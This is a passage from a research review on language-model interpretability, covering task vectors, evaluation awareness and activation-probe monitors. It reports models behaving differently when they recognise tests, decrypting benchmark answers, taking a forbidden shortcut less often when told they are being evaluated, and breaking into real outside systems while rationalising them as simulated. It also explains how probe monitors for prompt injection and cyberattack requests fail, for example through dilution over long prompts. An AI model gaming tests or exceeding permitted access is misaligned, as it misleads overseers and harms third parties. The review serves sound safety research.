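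In one test, the prompt's examples were for picking the last item of a list, but the inserted vector came from prompts for picking the first. The model gave the first item 78% of the time, even though its later layers could still attend to the examples.

### When one vector is not enough

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) later found that function vectors work better for some tasks than others. They made an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model give correct antonyms 96% of the time but reverse the sentiment of a text 36% of the time. In a Mistral model, the antonym vector achieved 88%, while the vector for capitalising a word achieved 6%.

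Some tasks may not fit into one vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors gave 42% accuracy on one-to-one mapping tasks and 62% to 85% on four other kinds. But the model also did worst on the one-to-one tasks when it had three ordinary examples, scoring 56%, so the vector accounts for only part of the gap. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found a clearer failure in Gemma 3 models. On two counting tasks, such as counting the fruits in a list, the models improved considerably with more examples, but vectors taken from 32 examples recovered less than half of that performance. Counting may need steps spread over several tokens or layers.

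Even when a vector works, it may represent more than the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts and found them nearly at right angles. They then looked for attention heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts share a concept, whatever the format or language, and summed those outputs to get what they call a concept vector. In all four models tested, the top five heads for concept vectors included none of the top five for function vectors.

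To compare the two, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B three examples of antonyms, two examples of English words with their French translations, and then the word "salty". Without steering, the model favoured a French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability when they added an antonym vector.

| Prompts used to make the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
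|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French, open-ended | "su" and "dou", +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| English, multiple-choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

"Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The French function vector therefore carried both the task and the language, while the multiple-choice one mostly carried the layout. Concept vectors separate the task from the language and layout better and are more portable, but they are weaker for steering and evidently contribute less to producing the answer. They usually raised the probability of the right answer less than function vectors from the matching format did, and had very little effect on prompts without examples.

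People more often set a task with an instruction than with examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to instructions. Where the original method used shuffled examples, they used uninformative text in place of the instruction. Of the 20 most influential heads for each kind of prompt, only four were the same in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Llama-3.2-3B. Vectors from instructions still raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

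Adding both kinds of vector usually worked better than adding either one alone. But for some models, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so the benefit came partly from a stronger intervention. The two ways of setting a task seem to use different, partly overlapping mechanisms. Davidson and colleagues note that they can't rule out a common representation that function vectors don't capture.

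### Whether the task lasts through an answer

Li and colleagues tested where in a prompt a model represents the task. Their prompts alternated between "Q:" and "A:", and they examined the activations at these letters, the colons and the line breaks. Once the model had read one full example, a probe at any of these positions could identify almost perfectly which of 14 tasks was under way. But for most tasks, transferring an activation to a prompt without examples made the model perform the task only if the activation came from the colon just before the answer.

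The probe's success doesn't show that the model keeps track of the task through neutral text. The "Q" and "A" tokens are the same in every task, but each is only a few words away from an example that reveals the task. Vocabulary could also help the probe, although it still did well on a subset of tasks with shared vocabulary. The transfer results show more directly that a task can be readable at a token even when its representation there can't make the model perform the task.

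The researchers then tested prompts with longer answers. Some repeated one task, such as giving the antonyms of three words, while others required a different operation on each word. They inserted the vector only at the colon before the answer. For some repeated tasks, its effect lasted through the whole answer, while for others it faded after the first output. When the answer combined different tasks, the vector restored only the first. Representations of the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers, but inserting activations only there didn't fully restore those tasks.

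Success on a repeated task is limited evidence that the vector's effect persists, because once the model has written "cold" in answer to "hot", it can infer the rest of the task from that example. In a mixed answer, the model can't infer from the first antonym that the next word needs translating, which may be why the vector's effect ended so abruptly there.

### Fetching a task and keeping up a style

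A model giving antonyms needs information about the task mainly at the token before each answer, whereas formality in a letter affects almost every word, from the salutation to the choice between "children" and "kids". The interventions reflect this difference. Kialy et al. and Diallo et al. add their vectors at every output token, while the standard test of a function vector adds it once. Li et al. recommend reinserting the task vector where one part of a task ends and another begins.

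Even so, the model could store the style and retrieve it at each token instead of carrying it forward. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) transferred a persona by changing keys and values in a model's middle layers, and the persona's typical wording did not decay over 150 tokens. This is consistent with the style being stored, because attention can return to the changed keys and values at any later token. However, each condition had only three samples.

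The model's output could also sustain the style. After a few casual words, a model that matches the style of its context will tend to continue casually, even if the original signal is gone. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a formality vector only at the last token of a prompt, replacing the model's first sentence with a neutral one, and measuring the formality of what follows.

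## Whether the conversation is a test or real use

Developers test a model before releasing it to predict how it will behave with real users. These predictions fail if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each. For example, a model that refuses to help with fraud only when it expects a grader to read its answer would pass a safety test and then help real fraudsters. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

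Evaluation awareness can also distort measures of ability. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the test's answers.

Recognition is easy to detect when a model states it, either in its answer or in the reasoning it writes beforehand. Such statements have already made some tests unusable. The final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the blackmail scenario from the emotion-vector study too often for its results there to be useful. Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime because Claude Haiku 4.5, like Sonnet 4.5, had often stated that it was being tested. The company expected that Haiku 4.5 also recognised the test in many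 runs where it said nothing (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for the same reason.

When a model recognises a test without mentioning it, researchers have to look for signs of that recognition in its activations.

### The first studies

Later work follows the approach of three studies from 2025, which Devbunova (2026) reviews in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*. Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Leading models scored about 0.83 on AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen real conversation. Chance is 0.5, and people scored about 0.92. Models can therefore use cues in the transcripts to distinguish tests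 from real use when asked, but this doesn't show that they do so unprompted.

Nguyen and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish tests from real use, using a model's activations on contrasting prompts. The probes also worked on datasets they weren't trained on. The probes classified safety benchmarks as tests, which suggests that the model represents these benchmarks as artificial.

Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it detected a test. They then found that removing a direction from its activations suppressed the test behaviour. This is causal evidence that the direction affects the behaviour, but it comes from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to behave this way.

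### When format and context conflict

Tests usually look like tests. A benchmark question often has four lettered options, while a real user writes something like "can you fix this email". A probe trained on benchmark questions and real chats could therefore score almost perfectly by detecting the layout. Devbunova's experiment separates the two by crossing context (test or real use) with format (benchmark or casual), which gives four sets of prompts:

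- Bench-Eval consists of questions from three standard benchmarks: MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
- Casual-Deploy consists of opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
- Casual-Eval consists of opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue.
- Bench-Deploy consists of ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

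Devbunova trained probes on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained the standard probe only on Bench-Eval and Casual-Deploy, where context and format agree. She trained the paired probe on all four sets, so format no longer predicted the context. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24. Results at other layers were similar.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
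|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench-Eval | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual-Eval | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual-Deploy | Real use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bench-Deploy | Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

When format and context conflicted, the standard probe almost always classified text by its format. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets. Formality can't explain it either, because when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote real messages in an academic tone but without a benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

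Devbunova concludes from the paired probe's success that it learned the context itself, but it was tested on new examples from the same four sets. It could have learned to recognise the topics ShareGPT users ask about, which rewriting doesn't remove, or the shorter length of the MuTual lines. Devbunova reports no text-only baseline to show how accurately such cues alone could separate the prompts. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as a test. Nguyen and colleagues' probes had flagged safety benchmarks, so the result evidently depends on how researchers build the probe. Many of the 920 prompts are plain harmful requests, though, which a model might reasonably treat as real use.

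The experiment's labels also record where a prompt came from, which may differ from what a model should infer from its text. Suppose a ShareGPT user asks which herb goes with lamb, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrites this as a question with four options. Most people would take the result for a quiz question. If the model also represents it as a test, a probe that classifies it as one has read the model correctly, even though the prompt is labeled as real use. Probes for a user's gender have the same problem when the model represents that gender incorrectly.

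A later study supports this reading. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models to classify Devbunova's prompts as tests or real use. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly classified more than 90% of the benchmark questions as tests, but it also classified almost all the real messages in benchmark format as tests, just as the standard probe had. Its AUROC was 0.491, and the best model's was only 0.622. Format therefore dominates the model's own classifications as well as the standard probe's, and the paired probe may detect information about a prompt's origin that the model doesn't use when asked.

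### Readings and stated recognition

Nayan and colleagues tested whether 37 open models could distinguish tests from real use in 500 chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' collection. The models came from seven families and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. Letting a model reason first made no reliable difference.

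Activations seem to hold more information than the models' answers. In one dataset, models had to judge from a question whether they were being tested or used. When the researchers reworded the questions, the accuracy of instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on its activations for the original wording still scored at least 0.98. Nayan and colleagues conclude that rewording disrupts the model's answer but not its representation. This doesn't establish that the representation is independent of content, because rewording preserves what a question is about, and a probe that detected subject matter would also survive it.

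To hold content constant, Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 matched pairs of prompts that Hua and colleagues had written. The prompts in each pair set the same task, but one indicates a real user and the other an evaluator. At each layer, they subtracted the test prompt's activation from the real-use prompt's and averaged the differences across pairs to get a direction. They scored a new prompt by how far its last token's activation lies along that direction, with a low score meaning that the prompt resembles a test.

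The researchers tested this on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection and questions from MASK, an honesty test. In every model, the best layer scored above 0.7. Choosing the best of several dozen layers inflates this score, and some layers scored below chance, but the researchers report that random directions did not separate the prompts in the same way. A more serious weakness is that WildChat and MASK differ in topic, style and length. Matched pairs keep these differences out of the probe's training, but the probe's direction could still respond to one of them.

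The probe's scores barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The researchers sampled three answers to each of 1,000 MASK questions, and GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers received a 0. The correlation between probe score and rating was at most 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions.

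Heidari and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's internal recognition of a test can differ from its stated recognition. But the experiment was very unlikely to find a strong link between the two. Every question came from the same test, so the probe's readings could not be compared with readings from real conversations, and very few answers had a rating above 0. An experiment that mixed tests with real requests, and used a model that mentions tests more often, would be more informative.

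The same researchers followed two Olmo 3 models through training. Each model's activations separated the two kinds of prompt to some extent even before instruction tuning. The first stage of instruction tuning improved the separation and changed its direction. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. The direction hardly changed after that, with similarities of at least 0.998 between later stages. Stated recognition also increased in the first stage, from 0.5% to 3.7% of answers in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger one. This fits Nayan and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning matters more than size.

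### Does recognition change behaviour?

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, each with several introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original form. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt announced that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. The models may become more cautious at any sign that the answer matters. If they simply behaved better when tested, the two introductions should have had opposite effects.

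Calling the situation hypothetical hardly changed average compliance, but it raised Qwen2-7B's by 30 percentage points. In a separate experiment with 2,587 pairs of prompts, a small DeepSeek model refused outright 16.5% of the time when the prompt described the task as real and 10.7% when it described the task as hypothetical. The model clearly complied about 11% of the time in both cases, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers.

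The researchers also compared six measures across the models, including how well each one recognised tests, how well a probe could distinguish tests from real use, and how much the introductions changed the model's behaviour. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures had a significant correlation. Models that were better at recognising tests were less affected by the introductions (a correlation of −0.79), and this held after the researchers allowed for model size. With only 32 to 36 models in each comparison, they could have missed weaker relationships.

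In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Claude models in a coding environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. The newer model, Fable 5.2, took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. If this result holds more widely, tests that Fable 5.2 recognises will make it look more honest than it is.

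The author calls the result tentative, and it comes from one environment. The added line also hints that someone is judging the model's conduct. Using a line that describes a speed benchmark instead would help show whether the model responds to being tested or to being judged on its conduct.

### Steering towards test or real use

Steering can make models talk about being tested. Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the test end of their direction while four of the models answered MASK questions. The average rating for stated test awareness rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and some of its answers were empty. The direction comes from prompts that mention an evaluator, so adding it might just make the model more likely to write about evaluators.

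Steering the other way didn't consistently reduce the ratings, but these models rarely mentioned tests to begin with. QwQ-32B mentions them more often, so it is a better model for studying suppression. Nayan and colleagues cite Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who steered that model and raised the share of responses showing test awareness from 17.8% to 58.0%, or lowered it to 0.8%.

Nayan and colleagues found that steering at a single layer had almost no effect on how well models recognised tests. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers had larger effects, which random vectors didn't reproduce. Steering towards "test" made harmful requests succeed more often, and steering towards "real use" made them succeed less often, with shifts of up to 7.5 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when tested. The steering direction may partly represent that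 nothing real is at stake, which would also fit Qwen2-7B's greater compliance in hypothetical situations.

Claude Mythos Preview responded differently, cooperating more with misuse when representations related to testing and monitoring were suppressed, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the model's system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model). The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. A safety test could therefore overstate how well Mythos Preview resists misuse, and we can't use the Llama results to predict the direction of the error in another model.

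### What recent system cards report

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", but Anthropic has seen only modest effects on its behaviour.

The September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes unspoken recognition of tests in more detail. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a network that turns an activation into a written explanation. With it, a Claude-based investigator looked for differences between what the model wrote and what its activations seemed to represent. In some transcripts, the model behaved well and never mentioned a test, but the explanations indicated that it represented the situation as one. In others, they indicated that the model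 represented its environment as fake and meant to test whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway.

In one simulated conversation, a user came to depend on the model for emotional support over many months. The model declined to make major decisions for the user and encouraged contact with other people and a therapist. The explanations described the exchange as a "reward-model scoring example", although neither the prompts nor the replies mentioned a grader. This description was broadly right, since the conversation was artificial.

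These examples don't show how common unspoken recognition is. They come from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and the activations all come from an early snapshot. Natural language autoencoders can also produce incorrect explanations of an activation. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns indicated a significant problem with the model's alignment. However, its August 2026 *Risk Report* includes among the assessment's limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

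The newest system card, which covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, does give a rate. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the card's main figures. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

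As cheema points out, the card has little or no information on how awareness changed the model's choices, or by how much. A model that becomes more careful when it detects a possible test could receive the same score as one that becomes careless. The link between awareness and choice is also the judge's interpretation of the readings. Confirming it would require suppressing the representation and checking whether the choice changes.

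### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

A model can also mistake real use for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

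Two of the four models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, reasoned that the internet they had reached was a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. An early version of Opus 4.6 treated the systems it found as part of the exercise but never described them as simulated.

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged this for only 1% of its actions, attributed the evidence to the simulation for 72%, and didn't address the question for the other 27%. When the researchers showed each piece of evidence to separate copies of the model without the rest of the transcript, the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. For the internal research model, the corresponding figures were 31% in context and 66% out of context.

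This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The researchers asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, while the original model had to consider this unprompted. The copies also hadn't read the false statement that there was no internet access. The instruction hierarchy requires a model to trust its instructions more than the output of its tools, which gives it some reason to explain away output that contradicts its instructions. Even so, Mythos 5 sometimes noticed that a system looked real and dismissed the thought one action later.

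Anthropic reported internal readings from Mythos 5, which referred to a simulation in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the natural language autoencoder's explanations indicated that the environment was real, though nothing in the nearby text did. A second tool found representations of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that described the environment as simulated, and at 8.2% in comparable sentences. Anthropic considers these results only weak evidence of hidden doubt, and inconclusive on their own. The 19% can't be interpreted without knowing how often the same signal appears when the environment really is simulated. In the internal research model's written reasoning, the readings revealed no unstated belief that the environment was real.

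The researchers also edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there. At one point in Mythos 5's transcript, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its original plan in every run only after a line stated outright that it had reached the public internet. Permission mattered more to Opus 4.7's behavior than whether the target was real. It also continued when the evidence of a real target was stronger, but a notice that access was forbidden cut its rate of engagement from about 69% to 23%.

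The internal research model depended more on what it had written about its surroundings. In the original transcript it stopped after recognising a real company's name, but when the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when the statement said it was simulated. A written conclusion can evidently control what this model does next. Because later tokens can attend to that conclusion in the context, a mistaken belief could persist in the text without a lasting signal in the activations.

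Mythos 5's answers to questions about its situation also changed with its context. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. The share fell to about 15% within a few hundred actions, then to almost zero after the software condensed the earlier transcript to save space. After a second condensation, it rose to about 40%. The real situation had not changed, so a change in the text was apparently enough to change the model's stated belief.

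### What this means for situational awareness

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether it is in training, under test or in use. The incidents show that a model can be good at judging individual clues and still be wrong about its situation as a whole. They also show why researchers need to measure how often a model mistakes real use for a test, as well as how often it recognises tests. If Mythos 5.2 treated 43% of tests and 43% of real conversations as tests, it would be suspicious but unable to tell the two apart.

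That error is difficult to measure safely in the situations where it matters most. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise to see how newer models would behave. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of a related exercise, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In the simulated version, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the experiment can't show whether they would have recognised a real environment.

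## Using these readings to monitor models

A monitor is a program that checks a model as it runs and raises an alert, or stops the model, when something looks wrong. Many monitors are second language models that read the first model's input and output. A probe on the monitored model's activations takes far less compute, because the model has already computed them, and the probe can respond to things the model hasn't written, such as that it recognizes a test. But the operator has to trust that a direction found in one set of texts means the same thing in a new conversation.

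### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested that assumption with factuality in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Factuality isn't a context fact, but researchers have proposed probes for it as lie detectors, and the experiment shows how context can change what a probe measures. The researchers wrote yes/no questions with known answers and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then trained a linear probe on the activations at the answer token to separate true answers from false ones. For each question,

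margin = (probe's score for the true answer) − (probe's score for the false answer)

The margins, added up over a set of questions, are positive when the probe mostly ranks true answers above false ones.

A short prompt with the statement that today was "opposite day" and two examples of inverted answers was enough to turn the total negative. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data to find a direction that works whether or not the model is inverting its answers.

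They then replayed two conversations that Gemma hadn't written, as though it had. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma's own accuracy changed as follows:

| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
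| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The improved probe showed a similar pattern. Its margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The chakras conversation is the clearer case, because the right answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute.

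Suppose a monitor treats any statement with a score below 0 as false. At the start of the conversation, a true answer about chakras scores 2 and a false one scores −3. By the end, the true answer scores −1 and the false one scores 2, so the monitor flags the true answer and passes the false one. Testing the probe on a few basic science questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the probe still classifies those correctly.

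Lampinen and colleagues think the representations change to fit the role the model is playing. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings switched depending on which side was speaking. A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had much the same effect as the replayed script. When they added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin moved much of the way back but stayed below zero.

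Stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations did. The readings hardly changed after the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma. Unusual claims in the context are therefore not enough to reverse the readings. It seems to matter whether the model has apparently made the claims in its own voice. However, there were only two stories, and they also differed from the conversations in length and number of turns.

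On this account, the probe measures something like whether a statement fits the role the model is playing. In a short prompt, the model plays a truthful assistant, so the statements that fit the role are also the true ones. Training on opposite-day prompts addressed only one way that fitting the role and being true can differ. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, so the problem may be worse in larger models.

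The effect of steering can also reverse. The researchers found a direction at the token before the answer that predicts whether the right answer is "Yes". Without a conversation, adding this direction made the model answer "Yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, adding it pushed the model towards "No", but after the consciousness conversation it still made "Yes" more likely. An intervention that passes a test in one long conversation may therefore fail in another. The main experiments used a different direction, the factuality direction, so this result doesn't show that the model uses the factuality direction to choose its answers.

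### Behaviour that carries over

Past replies can also affect what a model does next. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, a paper at ICML, ran three open models through simulated conversations of 20 turns. They recorded whether each reply contained a refusal, a false answer or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their measure of persistence adds two probabilities:

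persistence = P(behaviour, if the last reply had it) + P(no behaviour, if the last reply lacked it)

If a model refuses 70% of requests regardless of what came before, the sum is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The average across the six datasets was 1.31. Persistence was strongest for refusals, at 1.57 and 1.59, and weakest for false answers, at 1.12 and 1.13.

However, the researchers had ordered the questions so that neighbouring ones were similar, and a model often treats similar requests alike even if its last reply has no influence. They checked this in Llama-3.1-8B by holding the question fixed and comparing cases with different preceding behaviour. Their reported probabilities sum to between 1.03 and 1.20, with 1.17 and 1.05 for the two refusal datasets. History still has an effect, but much of the persistence in the main results probably comes from the similarity of the questions. The comparison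 is rough because the check covered one model and only questions on which it had shown both behaviours.

Simhi and colleagues also measured the angle between the average activations with and without each behaviour, at the first token of the answer. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 degrees for false answers. Across models and datasets, it correlated with persistence (0.78). They describe this as a "geometric trap" that holds the model in its current behaviour. But when they shuffled the questions so that topics changed at every turn, the angles stayed about the same and most of the persistence disappeared, so a large angle alone can't trap a model. Refusals also tend to open with the same few words, which could account for part of their large angle.

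When a model did change its behaviour, its activations turned through only 77% of the full angle on average. A probe may therefore give a weaker reading just after a change than once the behaviour is well established, and a threshold chosen on single exchanges could miss the change.

### Noticing a change of task

A monitor can also compare a model's activations with those from a moment earlier in the same conversation. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used this to detect prompt injection in outside text such as web pages and emails. They recorded the activation at the last token twice, first when the model had read only the user's task and again after it had also read the outside text:

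change = (activation after the outside text) − (activation before it)

A linear probe then classified the change as clean or suspicious. The user's task is present both times, so the subtraction removes much of what is specific to it, and the monitor doesn't need a list of permitted tasks. To strengthen the signal, the researchers ended each prompt by asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, though this turned out not to be essential.

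The best probes scored an AUROC of at least 0.99 on six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The inserted instructions in their training data were all harmless, such as trivia questions, but the test included malicious ones. On a harder private collection with longer documents, more languages and subtler wording, the score for one model fell to 0.934. Retraining the probe on similar data raised the score to 0.989, compared with 0.959 for a commercial text classifier.

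One test used nearly the same questions in suspicious and clean texts. The suspicious texts contained an instruction to answer the question, while the clean texts mentioned it in passing and gave the answer. Probes on two early layers scored 0.618 and 0.577, but those from the middle layers onwards scored 0.989 or more. The later layers evidently distinguish an instruction from a mention, but every suspicious text introduced its question with the same short phrase, so a simple text classifier might have done just as well.

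The changes were about as large when the model ignored the inserted instruction as when it followed it. The probe therefore detects text that the model represents as an instruction, and an operator needs a different signal to predict whether the model will follow it.

### Five signals on the same prompts

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals for detecting prompt injection on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts with injected instructions and 1,000 harmless ones. Every prompt had the same system message and two labelled fields, one for the user's task and one for the outside text. A detector therefore couldn't succeed by recognising the layout, as the standard probe for tests did.

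One signal was an adapted role probe, which measured how much the model's internal representation of the outside text resembled that of a system message. It separated injected prompts from matched harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.707 on Qwen and 0.770 on Gemma. If the readings for injected and harmless prompts formed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts would catch about 19% of injected ones at an AUROC of 0.707, and about 69% at 0.935, the best overall score in the study.

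Gupta and Tembey don't isolate how much the matching affected the role readings. They also measured resemblance to system text, whereas the original work on injection measured resemblance to the user's text. In an earlier model, resemblance to system text depended heavily on position. So their scores don't show how well the original role probes would do.

Splitting the attacks by whether the model followed them shows the largest differences between the signals. Each score below compares one of the two groups with the same set of harmless prompts.

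| Signal | Qwen, followed | Qwen, not followed | Gemma, followed | Gemma, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside text resembles a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention shifts to the outside text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Probe for exposure to an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Probe for injected prompts at the last token | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
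| Activations point to attack-related words | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

The first three signals are better at detecting successful attacks, and the last two at detecting failed ones. A possible reason is that an obvious injection is easy for the model to recognise and reject, so strong signs of recognition often accompany failed attacks. Attention to the outside text is closer to what makes an attack succeed, since the model has to use that text to obey it. However, the successful attacks may also differ from failed ones in wording or length, and the researchers had deliberately strengthened some of them.

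A model can also recognise an injection and fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B in which an exposure probe flagged 634 turns that contained injections. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

### Probes in production

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The purpose of a request is a context fact that is hard to read, because someone defending a network may ask much the same questions as someone attacking it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones. They tested prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and contained a harmful request alongside large amounts of ordinary code.

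| Classifier | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, multi-turn | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

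An attention probe computes a weighted average over all tokens and learns to give more weight to suspicious ones. If 100 harmful tokens each have about 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, they make up 94% of the average in a prompt of 1,000 tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens they make up under 2%, so the probe misses them among the ordinary code.

Training on long prompts fixes this but took 22 times the resources. Kramár and colleagues instead computed the weighted average over windows of ten tokens and took the highest result, so that harmless text elsewhere can't dilute it. But taking a maximum risks false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to trigger one. One probe that used the highest-scoring individual tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

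Multi-turn conversations remain harder, even though the training data included them. In these tests, the user begins with harmless or ambiguous questions and gradually reveals a harmful purpose. Every ten-token window may look harmless by itself, although each activation can contain information from earlier turns. Among the probes trained with a plain linear readout, the one that missed the fewest of these attacks missed 5.4%, but it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security, so its low miss rate doesn't show that it detected harmful purpose.

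False alarms matter because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. The probe with short windows flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, so in a million requests it would raise about 7,000 false alarms while catching about 91 of the 100 attacks. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

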